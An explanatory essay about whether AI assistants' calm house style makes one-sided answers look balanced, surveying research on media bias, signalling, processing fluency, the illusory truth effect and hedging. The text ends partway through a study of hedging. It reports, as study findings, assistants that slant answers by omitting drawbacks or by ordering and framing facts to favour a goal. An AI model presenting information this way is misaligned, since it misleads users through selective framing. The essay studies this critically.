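# Calm, neutral wording as a sign of credibility, and how it can hide one-sided answers

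## Tone, balance and completeness are different things

Readers judge whether a text is accurate and fair partly by whether its wording is calm and neutral. This is mostly sensible, because a furious writer has an obvious motive to leave out the other side's case, and editors train reporters to keep their feelings out of their copy. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write in this even tone by default, whether the subject is tax law or abortion. If an answer uses that tone but covers only one side of a dispute, readers may mistake the calm for balance.

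A text's *register* is its word choice, emotional intensity, expressed certainty and layout, as distinct from its content. An assistant's *house style* is the register it uses by default because of its training and instructions. A register has *tone neutrality* when it is free of loaded, emotional or judgmental words. A reader can check for this without knowing anything about the subject.

*Substantive fairness* means that a text's content treats competing positions fairly in which facts and arguments it includes, how strong they are and how much weight they get. Fair weight need not be equal weight, since presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one is *false balance*. To check for substantive fairness, a reader has to know which facts and arguments could have been included.

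A *partial answer* leaves out considerations that a fair answer would include. "Partial" can mean incomplete, as in a partial payment, or biased, as in a partial referee. Every short answer is incomplete, often harmlessly. An answer is *one-sided* when its omissions favour one position.

### Four answers about electric buses

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether their city should buy electric buses. Three considerations speak for the purchase:

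- Electric buses use less energy. Electric school buses run two to five times as efficiently as conventional ones on average, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US energy laboratory, in *Cold Weather Impacts on Electric School Bus Performance in Aurora, Colorado*.
- They reduce greenhouse gas emissions, as Max Zhang, a mechanical engineer at Cornell University, points out in WRVO's *Study shows switch to electric buses poses challenges* (2025).
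- They reduce people's exposure to diesel exhaust, which Zhang counts as a health benefit.

Three speak against it:

- They cost more. The median price was $1,074,000, against $591,000 for a diesel bus, in the procurement contracts from 2015 to 2025 that underlie Eno Center for Transportation & CALSTART's *What does a transit bus cost?*
- They do worse in the cold. Zhang's group followed seven buses on 41 routes around Ithaca, New York, for two years, the work behind *Assessing the cold weather impact on battery electric transit buses* (2025). Energy use rose by 48 percent between 25 and 32°F (about −4 to 0°C).
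- Large electrical upgrades take a long time. Californian transit agencies named this among their common problems in the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Comprehensive Review of California's Zero-Emission Bus Program Readiness* (2026).

An assistant could use this material in a calm or a heated register, and could give both sides or one.

*Calm and two-sided:*

> Electric buses use energy more efficiently than diesel buses, reduce greenhouse gas emissions and lower people's exposure to diesel exhaust. But their typical price is about 80 percent higher, they use more energy in cold weather, and electrical upgrades can take a long time. The best choice may depend on local conditions.

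*Calm and one-sided:*

> Electric buses offer several benefits. They use energy more efficiently than diesel buses. Electric school buses, for example, are on average two to five times as efficient as conventional ones. Electric buses also reduce greenhouse gas emissions and people's exposure to diesel exhaust, including for passengers, drivers and residents along the route. The best choice may depend on local conditions.

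*Heated and two-sided:*

> The benefits of electric buses are staggering! They crush diesel buses on efficiency, slash greenhouse gases and spare people from choking on filthy exhaust. The drawbacks are brutal! The typical price is an outrageous 80 percent higher, cold weather sends energy use through the roof, and electrical upgrades can drag on for ages. And yes, of course it depends on the city!

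*Heated and one-sided:*

> The benefits of electric buses are staggering! They crush diesel buses on efficiency. Electric school buses do, on average, a stunning two to five times better than conventional ones. They slash greenhouse gases. They spare passengers, drivers and whole neighbourhoods from choking on filthy exhaust. And yes, of course it depends on the city!

Every sentence in the calm one-sided answer is true. The efficiency figure comes from NLR, the points about greenhouse gases and exhaust come from Zhang, and the opening line introduces them. The closing line could hardly be false. It is a *hedge*, a phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim, and it seems to acknowledge the other side but names no drawback. The answer would pass a fact-check, but a transit manager in Ithaca who relied on it would learn nothing about the price, the winters or the wait for the power supply.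 The heated two-sided answer would serve that manager better, even though it fails any test of tone neutrality.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, built 160 test scenarios on much the same plan, each with three facts for a decision and three against, all stipulated as true. One of their scores measures how lopsided an answer's selection is:

$$\text{selection} = \frac{\text{favourable facts included}}{3} - \frac{\text{adverse facts included}}{3}$$

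Both two-sided bus answers score 3/3 − 3/3 = 0, and both one-sided answers score 3/3 − 0/3 = 1. A fifth answer that mentioned only exhaust and price would also score 0 (1/3 − 1/3), but its *coverage* (the share of a fixed list of relevant facts or arguments that an answer contains) would be two out of six, lower than the one-sided answers' three out of six. So a less complete answer can be more balanced. The score treats all facts as equal, though a city with no money might reasonably care about the price more than everything else on the list.

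### Slant in the words and slant in the facts

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019), a study of newspapers, distinguished *lexical bias*, which is slant in the choice of words, from *informational bias*, which is slant in the choice of facts. Later work on automatic bias detection adopted this form of the distinction. Lexical bias usually sits inside a sentence, and an editor can remove it while keeping the meaning. Informational bias survives such editing. We can test the bus answers the same way. Changing the vocabulary turns the heated answers into the calm ones, but rewording a one-sided answer won't restore the price it left out.

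Fan and colleagues built the BASIL dataset to see how common each kind is. They picked 100 news events, ten for each year from 2010 to 2019, and took one article each from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post for every event. Annotators read the three articles together without knowing which outlet had published each, and marked every stretch of text that tended to sway a reader's feelings towards one of the main people or groups in the story. Two annotators worked on each set separately, then met to settle their differences.

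The 300 articles contained 1,727 marked stretches of text, of which 1,249 (72.3 percent) showed informational bias and 478 (27.7 percent) showed lexical bias. These proportions hardly differed between outlets. Lexical bias clustered in the first quarter of an article, while informational bias appeared throughout. The researchers suggest this is because writers try to hook the reader early on. Almost half of the informational bias (48.7 percent) was in quotations, which let a reporter include an accusation, such as that a politician is a liar, without making it in their own words.

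One of their examples resembles the problem with assistants. A Huffington Post article described the congressman Raúl Labrador as "an ambitious, sometimes savvy politician". Fan and colleagues classified this as informational bias because the phrase sounds neutral and factual but conveys the author's opinion, which no rephrasing could remove without changing the meaning.

The counts are less reliable than they look, because before discussion the annotators agreed poorly on which words to mark. On a scale where 1 means identical markings, they scored 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias, which was rarer. Liberal annotators sometimes marked a mention of a conservative policy as an attack on the politician who held it. To decide whether a detail was ordinary background or an attempt to sway the reader, annotators often checked whether the other two articles included it. That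 was a good method, but someone reading only one article can't use it.

BASIL also can't capture omissions like the one in the bus example, because annotators can mark only what is on the page. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) gives omission bias its own name and keeps "informational bias" for speculative, tangential or irrelevant additions. Later work often uses "informational bias" more broadly, for slant through facts included, left out or stressed. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies a fact-level measure of this broader sense to AI answers. The broader sense is the useful one for assistants, but the 72 percent figure covers only additions, in political news by human reporters, so it does not estimate how often assistants leave things out.

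### Why a calm voice counted for something

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2024) describes credibility signals as small units of information, such as a text's factuality, bias or use of persuasion techniques, which an assessor combines into an overall judgement. Economists use "signal" more strictly, to mean a visible feature that gives information about a quality people can't see directly. A feature of a text is informative in this sense only if texts with the quality show it more often than texts without it.

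In the classic explanation for such a link, from Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets, a signal takes less effort for people who have the quality it indicates. Suppose a writer would spend up to *b* in effort to be believed. A writer who has studied both sides of the bus question can produce a measured, well-organised page with effort *c*₁, while one who hasn't needs more effort, *c*₂, to fake it. If *c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂, only the writer who studied the question will produce the page, so the page is good evidence of that study. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ both fall to nearly zero, everyone will produce measured pages, and the pages will no longer show who studied the question.

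Suppose, for illustration, that half of all texts are careful, and that 90 percent of careful texts but only 30 percent of careless ones sound measured. Then 75 percent of the measured texts are careful, so a measured tone is evidence of care. If 90 percent of careless texts came to sound measured too, that figure would fall to 50 percent, the same as for all texts, and tone would no longer help the reader tell careful texts from careless ones.

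Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, review decades of theory about honest signals in animals and conclude that the costs honest signallers actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient to keep signals honest. A difference in costs or benefits between honest and dishonest senders can keep them honest. So "a free signal is worthless" is shorthand for "a signal that is equally easy and equally rewarding for everyone is worthless". Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, apply this to writing. A carefully tailored email used to be evidence of its author's interest because uninterested people found it harder to write, and AI shrinks that difference. They add that the evidence weakens even for emails people wrote themselves, since the recipient can no longer tell which those are.

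*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured such a collapse in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring an application more closely to the job by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted that the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, tailoring stopped predicting completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. In a simulated market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

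In science, the link between polished writing and quality seems to have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance in papers with them. Their detector used only abstracts and will have missed heavily edited AI text, and publication is a rough measure of quality, but peer-review scores from a large machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Readers who still treat polish as a sign of quality in these conditions will judge papers less accurately than before. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) derives this result for journals. Reviewers who are mildly impressed by good writing do little harm while polish is hard to produce, but they can turn a useful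 journal into a harmful one when it becomes easy.

All of this concerns polish as a sign of ability or effort. Extending it to calmness as a sign of balance is an analogy, though a fairly close one. A human writer who left out the costs of electric buses might reveal the bias with a sneer or an exclamation mark. An assistant with a fixed house style will not, so the reader can't tell from the tone which of the two calm answers they are reading.

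### The argument in four premises

The suspicion that calm wording hides one-sided answers rests on four claims:

1. A calm register raises trust in a text, whatever the text contains.
2. AI assistants share a calm register.
3. Some of their answers are one-sided.
4. Readers, and those who grade AI answers, do not correct for tone.

If all four claims are true, readers mistake some one-sided answers for balanced ones because the wording is calm. Any of the claims could be false, and each needs different evidence to test it.

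If the claim about trust is right, readers should rate an answer as fairer or more credible when its wording is calmer and its content is the same. This rise in ratings is the *tone premium*. One test would give some readers the calm two-sided bus answer and others the heated version. Equal ratings, or higher ratings for the heated version, would count against the claim. So would a premium that appeared only for the two-sided pair, because the argument depends on calm wording also raising ratings of the one-sided answer.

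In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compares a model's tone before and after the further training that makes it an assistant. She gave 84 opening phrases to both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Asked to continue "Medicare for All would", the raw model wrote that it would "be a disaster for the American people", while the assistant version soberly described the proposal. This supports the premise that assistants share a calm tone, but the evidence comes from a single, old model. Large differences in tone between current assistants would undermine the premise, and so would a finding that they become heated when they give one-sided answers. In that case, tone would be a useful warning to readers.

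Tam's results are also evidence against the third premise, since the trained model answered political prompts with several perspectives and no discernible partisan stance. JANUS provides similar evidence about outright omission. Giannouris and colleagues gave 12 model configurations all six facts and, in one condition, an employer's goal such as raising enrolment. The models almost never dropped the inconvenient facts, and the largest shift in the selection score was 0.03, about a tenth of one fact. Instead, they put favourable facts earlier and described them in kinder terms. However, an assistant that answers the bus question from memory isn't given a list of facts, so it could omit them more often. The premise would be refuted if answers to many contested questions were checked against lists drawn up in advance and the omissions favoured no side.

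The evidence on whether readers correct for tone is mixed. Employers in Galdin and Silbert's study learned to discount tailored applications. But according to *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI is widely used to write them. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two news summaries was more biased. In 80 percent of 50 pairs, the majority chose the one that scored higher on a count of emotive words. The design could not show whether people were responding to the words or to slanted facts that accompanied them. Language models that grade other models' answers, called *model judges*, need separate testing.

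A tone premium alone would not show that anyone is misled. Suppose that calmness adds two points to the rating of every bus answer and one-sidedness takes off three, whether the text is calm or heated. Readers would then overrate calm texts but still rate a one-sided calm answer below a balanced one. The argument depends on *masking*, which is a smaller rating gap between balanced and one-sided content when the text is calm than when it is heated. If the two gaps are equal, the fourth premise fails in the form the argument needs. Equal gaps can also mean that both are zero, because readers who have never heard of the electrical upgrades will not notice their absence in either tone. One-sided answers would then pass as balanced because readers lack knowledge, and a livelier house style would not help.

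## Why text that is easy to read seems truer

If a calm register raises trust, a well-known possible explanation from psychology is *processing fluency*, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. It includes perceptual fluency, the ease of making out the words, and conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping what they mean. People are somewhat more inclined to believe what they can take in easily, and measured, orderly prose may be easier to read than a rant.

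A text can be easy to process because its type is clear or because the reader has met its claim before. The reader feels this ease, often without knowing its cause, and takes it as evidence that the text is true. For example, someone who has read five articles about the efficiency of electric buses will find the sixth easy to read, and may take that as a sign that its claim is right, even though the ease comes from having read the first five.

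Researchers test whether ease of reading makes text seem truer by changing one source of ease and checking whether people's ratings of truth go up. They have tried repetition, visual clarity and wording, and the results differ so much that findings about one can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Repetition

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the experiment that started this research. People attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one they read 60 plausible but obscure claims about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects, and marked on a scale how confident they were in the truth or falsity of each. One was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Over the sessions, people became more confident that the repeated statements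 were true, whether or not they were, while ratings of the others stayed level. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations (*g* = 0.37, 95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which would lift a statement from the 50th percentile of truth ratings to about the 64th. An earlier meta-analysis, *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), found similar effects of 0.39 for statements compared with their own earlier ratings and 0.53 for repeated statements compared with new ones.

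Small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from this literature, and 139 of the 182 studies raised some concern about bias, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. But the figure of 0.37 is already corrected for the missing small studies, so the effect is very probably real, though modest.

Repetition is separate from tone, though, since a writer can repeat a furious claim as easily as a calm one. If an assistant offers the same three arguments for electric buses whenever the subject comes up, regular users may find those arguments more and more convincing, whatever the tone. The wording needn't be the same each time. In the 16 comparisons where the second encounter was a paraphrase, Ye and colleagues found an effect at least as large as for exact repetition.

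Researchers also disagree about whether fluency explains the effect. According to the rival *referential theory*, repetition strengthens the links between related ideas in memory, and a statement seems true when it fits those links. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) discusses an experiment that favours this view. After reading "Othello was the last opera of Verdi", people processed "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" faster but believed it less, whereas ease alone should have made them believe it more.

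The fluency account also has trouble explaining results under time pressure. A quick feeling of ease should matter more when people have no time to think, but *Judging fast and slow* found that hurrying them did not increase the effect. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) reports more mixed evidence. People read repeated questions faster, as the fluency account predicts, but they also showed a general tendency to answer "true".

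Vogel and colleagues suggest that the two theories may describe the same process, because conceptual fluency includes the ease of fitting a statement to what one already knows. For repetition, the dispute may then be largely about terminology. The difference still matters for register, because if a statement seems true mainly because it fits with memory, smoother prose may add little to its credibility.

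### Visual clarity

Changing how a statement looks is a purer test of fluency, because the claim and the reader's past exposure to it stay the same. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true at the rate expected by chance and the easy-to-read ones true more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

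Vogel and colleagues compared the effect of this kind of ease with that of repetition. They had 264 online workers read 28 trivia statements, then showed them 56 more, half of which paraphrased the earlier ones. Half of the paraphrased statements and half of the new ones appeared in high contrast to the background, and the rest in low contrast. One group rated how true each statement was on a six-point scale. Repetition raised the average from 4.09 to 4.52, while high contrast raised it only from 4.26 to 4.36. The other group rated how pretty the statements looked. High contrast raised that rating by a full point, and repetition made no detectable difference.

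People rating prettiness may have stopped reading the statements. So in a second experiment, 102 participants learned which rating to give only after the statement had disappeared. Repetition now raised perceived truth by 0.82 points, and contrast raised it by 0.24. People apparently give more weight to the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question, rather than responding to a single, general feeling of ease.

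Even the small effect of contrast may not be reliable. In two online studies, reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found that participants read statements with high colour contrast faster, a sign that the text was easier to process, but didn't judge them truer. After combining their data with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Assistants' answers often have tidy headings and lists, but these experiments give little reason to think that a tidy layout makes an answer more believable.

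### Rhyme and wording

People may find a saying more accurate when it rhymes, though the experiment that suggests this is hard to interpret. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, took 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings from dictionaries of aphorisms and proverbs and wrote two non-rhyming versions of each. "Woes unite foes", for example, became "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty undergraduates each read ten sayings that rhymed and twenty that did not, and rated how accurately they described human behaviour. On a nine-point scale, the rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the two non-rhyming versions 5.15 and 5.33. Asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate than others, all 60 students said no.

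A gap of more than a point is large for this research. But the students also rated how easily they understood each saying, and the rhyming versions had no advantage (7.06, against 6.83 and 7.11). McGlone and Tofighbakhsh therefore proposed that people treat beauty as a sign of truth, a habit they named after Keats's line equating beauty and truth. Their follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), explained the effect by processing fluency instead. If so, the fluency must come more from sound than from meaning. *Parallelisms and deviations*, a study of poetic language, reports that proverbs reworded to remove rhyme and metre become less succinct and memorable but easier to understand.

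Sayings are also an odd way to test how people judge truth. "Woes unite foes" is so vague that people who rate it as highly accurate may mean little more than that it is well put. This is less likely with a specific claim, such as one about the price of a bus.

Ordinary wording is closer to register than rhyme or colour is, and the best evidence on it is a failed replication of a 2010 study by Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke. The 2010 study reported that people believed trivia more when the sentence had a concrete verb. "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer than a version in which the play "is by" Dickens, though both are false. Hansen and Wänke estimated the effect at 0.48 standard deviations, with 46 participants.

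In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment with about five times as many people and a plan registered beforehand. They consulted Hansen on the design and used translations of the original statements. The effect was 0.08 among 246 students in British and American classrooms (95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.18) and 0.11 among 220 people online (−0.01 to 0.22). Both intervals include zero and exclude effects half the size of the original or larger.

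This result does not refute the tone premium, because concreteness and calmness are different properties. But it shows that a plausible effect of wording on belief, which other researchers had cited about a hundred times, can mostly disappear in a larger sample.

### Is it a mistake to trust ease?

Relying on fluency can be sensible, even though the name "illusory truth effect" suggests an error. People mostly say what they believe, and a question of fact has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose 100 people tell you the year a bridge opened. Forty know it, and sixty guess evenly among twenty years that include the right one. You will hear the right year 43 times and each wrong year three times. The right year will therefore be the most familiar, even though 57 of the 100 answers are wrong.

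The argument depends on people making different errors. If the sixty people had all copied the same wrong year from one website, that year would be more familiar than the correct one, by sixty to forty. A widely used assistant could have a similar effect, since it can give the same mistaken or one-sided account to many people, who then repeat it.

In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) argued that people learn to trust statements that are easy to process because such statements are usually true, and showed that people can also learn the opposite. In one experiment, participants practised on statements where those in easily legible colours were false and those in faint colours were true. Afterwards they judged repeated statements to be less true than new ones, so they had applied what they learned about colour to repetition.

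Vogel and colleagues describe a later experiment with a similar training phase, in which participants then judged statements that varied in both colour and repetition. Participants applied the reversed rule to colour but still treated repetition as a sign of truth. This is reasonable, because daily life gives people grounds to link familiarity with truth, but there is no obvious reason why true statements should be in darker ink.

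The defence applies to calm prose only if calm texts are true more often than heated ones. But even if every calm text were true and every heated one false, calmness would not be a sign that an answer is complete.

### When readers discount the feeling

People can set the feeling of ease aside, at least partly, if something prompts them to. The most effective prompt is information that a claim is false. Ye and colleagues found that when people received such a cue around the time they first saw a statement, repeated statements seemed slightly less true on average than new ones (−0.18). The cues included corrections, unreliable sources and strong hedges such as "it is unlikely that" at the start of a statement. Simple labels had little effect, though this is based on only five results.

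Repetition also sways people less if they judge whether a statement is true when they first read it. Doing so cut the repetition effect to 0.10, compared with 0.47 when people read passively, although this protection seems to wear off after about two days. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, 239 moderators first rated headlines for either accuracy or interest. Rating accuracy cancelled the extra belief that repetition gave to false headlines.

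General warnings are weaker. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between studies that told people some statements might be false and studies that didn't. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, warned people about the truth effect itself. Their first warning made no measurable difference. When they added control questions and reminders to make sure people had understood, the warning reduced the effect without removing it. Similarly, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's follow-up found a smaller rhyme effect when people were cautioned to separate a saying's poetry from its meaning.

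All these remedies focus readers on whether a statement is true or how to judge its truth, which limits their use against one-sided answers. A reader who checked each sentence of the calm, one-sided bus answer would find every one correct, and might then trust the whole answer more.

### From a trivia statement to a contested question

Trivia experiments favour fluency because researchers choose statements that participants can't judge from knowledge, leaving little to outweigh a faint feeling of ease. Content matters far more when people have more to go on. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. Ye and colleagues put the effect of repeating headlines at 0.17. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because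 the two figures come from different designs.

The effect of repetition extends beyond trivia. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (2026) lists studies that found it for opinions, moral judgements, product claims and health information, which are closer to the questions people argue about. However, an assistant's answer is usually a paragraph or more, with reasons that support each other and perhaps a source or two. Vogel and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory have many cues, so an effect that appears when ease is the only cue may shrink. It could also survive, since a reader who knows nothing about buses and has only two minutes may not use the other cues.

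In most of these experiments, the same person also sees both repeated and new statements, or both clear and faint ones, and the contrast makes the ease noticeable. Someone who asks an assistant one question gets one answer and has no clumsier version to compare it with. Ye and colleagues found only five results from designs in which each person judged only repeated or only new statements. The average effect was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether repetition made statements seem truer.

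The larger difficulty is that perceived truth and perceived balance are different judgements. Participants in the trivia experiments judged how true a statement was. To judge balance, readers must think about what is missing, which they have little reason to do with a single sentence about an opera or a Chilean city. Ease of reading might make readers feel that nothing is missing, but that is a separate hypothesis that experiments on perceived truth cannot confirm.

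If the hypothesis is right, one-sided answers may have an advantage unrelated to tone. Readers of the calm two-sided bus answer have to weigh benefits against drawbacks. The one-sided version gives them less to reconcile, so it may be easier to follow. If an experiment compared only these two answers, researchers could not tell whether readers were responding to the missing drawbacks or to the easier read.

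## When cautious wording gains trust and when it loses it

Readers can see a hedge, though they rarely notice how easy a text is to read. "Electric buses may reduce costs" could come from a careful writer who knows the evidence is incomplete, or from an unsure one who hasn't looked it up. An assistant that writes "may" and "could" gains trust if readers usually assume it is being careful, even when its answer is one-sided, and loses some if they assume it is unsure.

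In experiments, cautious wording has raised trust, lowered it, and often had no effect. The results differ partly because researchers use "hedge" to mean different things. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) distinguishes *lexical hedges*, words such as "might" and "could", from *discourse-based hedges*, which state a limitation, such as a study's small sample.

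### Scientists who admit limitations

The best-known evidence that hedging helps comes from Jakob Jensen's work on cancer news, which journalists usually strip of caveats. For his dissertation, *Simplifying Science* (2007), Jensen had 910 students read one of five articles about cancer research. He varied how much scientific uncertainty each article included (none, a little or a lot) and whether it came from the scientists who did the research or from unconnected scientists. Students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the article included more uncertainty and the scientists who did the research expressed it.

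On the same question, later researchers usually cite Jensen's 2008 journal article. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, hedging by the study's own scientist made both that scientist and the journalist seem more trustworthy, but did not change ratings of expertise. One plausible reason is that scientists who point out a weakness in their own work seem to speak against their own interest, which makes them look more honest but not more skilled.

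The finding has held up only partly. When researchers repeated the study with people recruited in shopping malls, hedging made the journalist more credible but not the scientist. In a study about long COVID, a scientist lost trust after hedging an estimate of how common the condition is. That hedge was unusually strong because the scientist called the result "of limited significance", which comes close to withdrawing it. Gretton and Mastroianni conclude that admitting limitations in health news mostly does no harm and sometimes helps.

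These experiments can't show that cautious tone by itself increases trust, because the hedged articles also contained more information. A reader who learns that a study was small may trust the article for disclosing that, rather than for its tone.

### Speakers who sound unsure

Lexical hedges change the wording without adding facts, and early research suggested that they reduce credibility. Studies of courtroom testimony found that lower-status witnesses hedged more than judges and experts, and researchers called this style "powerless" language. In *Linguistic power and persuasion*, Holtgraves and Lasky (1999) had people listen to a persuasive message with or without frequent hedges, hesitations and tag questions (such as "isn't it?"). Those who heard the powerless version thought less of the speaker and the arguments.

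But the experiment changed three features of speech at once, including hesitations, which an assistant's written answer doesn't have. When researchers test written hedges alone, the harm mostly disappears. Gretton and Mastroianni cite several studies in which words like "might" did not change trust in the sources of claims about cancer, vaccines or masks. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) describes another study, in which "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no more or less credible.

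The kind of hedge can also matter. In a 2008 experiment by Amanda Durik and colleagues, colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave people a worse impression of the writer, but only among those who scored lower on scientific reasoning. Professional hedges such as "may" did not have this effect. Assistants mostly use professional hedges, so they probably lose little trust by hedging, but there is no sign in this research that they gain any.

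### Doubtful numbers and disagreeing experts

Research on statistics has found similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) reports five large experiments that varied the topic, the amount of uncertainty and how it was expressed. Overall, admitting uncertainty slightly lowered trust in the numbers. The drop was linked to explicit statements in words, such as "There is some uncertainty around this estimate". When a text used only words such as "about" or "estimated", readers did not register the uncertainty.

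Giving a range usually reduces trust less than giving a vague verbal warning, though not always. In one study of COVID-19 death forecasts, people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

Hedging may also limit the loss of trust when a claim later turns out to be wrong. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people first read a confident or an uncertain message about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, and then learned that they worked less well than previously stated. Trust in the government representative fell less among those who had read the uncertain message. An assistant would gain from this only if its users later found out how accurate its claims had been.

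Disagreement among experts tends to lower trust more. People who read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent ones. This is a problem for fair answers, which often have to report that experts disagree, while one-sided answers can give the impression that they don't. But the participants rated the scientists, not whoever reported the dispute, so an assistant that reports one might not lose trust.

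### Hedged, plain and confident AI answers

Experiments have also not shown that hedging makes AI answers more credible. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of three levels of expressed confidence and two levels of detail. Low-confidence answers contained hedges ("I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro"), high-confidence ones contained words like "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither. Detailed answers had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the others had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic.

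The 304 participants each judged 24 claims, half of them factual and half matters of opinion. They rated each claim on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI answer and rated it again. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's position:

$$\text{belief shift} = a \cdot (x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}})$$

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if the AI opposed it. Someone who went from 40 to 55 on a claim the AI supported would have a shift of 15.

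The average shift was 15.6 points after plain answers, 13.2 after confident ones and 10.6 after hedged ones. Plain answers also made people more likely to change sides than hedged answers did, but confident answers did not. People moved away from the AI's position most often after hedged answers (553 times, compared with 429 after plain answers and 425 after confident ones). More detail also made answers more persuasive.

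In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so the hedges made people less willing to accept correct answers. The researchers' language model also wrote in the plain style by default. This fits the idea that an assistant's even tone is persuasive, but suggests that its hedges are not the reason. The study has two limits: each participant saw all three styles, which makes the differences easier to notice than in ordinary use, and people can move towards an answer without judging it fair.

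Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided the first problem by showing each of 800 people a single AI explanation, which discussed an image and a short scenario and ended with a moral verdict. The researchers left some explanations sound and planted an error in the others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "clearly" or "without doubt" in the confident one.

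Participants reported an error in 50.4 percent of the hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones. These figures include false alarms, because some of the explanations were sound. The gap between hedged and neutral explanations could easily be chance, so the main finding is that confident wording makes readers less likely to report an error. Tone had no detectable effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.56 for hedged explanations and 2.70 for both of the others. An assistant that avoids confident wording therefore has more errors reported and gains no extra trust.

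### Hedges in the right places

Lower trust is useful if the answers people trust less are the wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether hedges can achieve this, using a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person sees the target pattern and describes a piece, and the AI picks one and places it. The person normally can't see the AI's board, so if two pieces fit the description "pink spiral", the AI can choose the wrong one without the person noticing.

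The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges from such puzzles and asked whether they would accept each move. The AI, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only about 36 percent of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% | 85.5 |
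| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% | 85.7 |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 36.4% | 73.7% | 58.5 |
| Description, plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% | 56.6 |
| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 30.1% | 64.8% | 83.3 |

People who saw only the original messages accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. In the third version, the researchers, who knew the answers, hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People accepted the hedged moves in 34 percent of responses, compared with 59 percent when the same descriptions had no hedges (*p* = 0.014). Acceptance of right moves hardly changed.

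No real assistant could hedge this way, since it would have to know which of its answers were wrong. So the researchers also tried a version that an assistant could use. They asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and calculated how spread out its probabilities were:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

*H* is zero when the model assigns all its probability to one piece and rises as that probability spreads across others. The researchers added a hedge whenever *H* exceeded 1.34.

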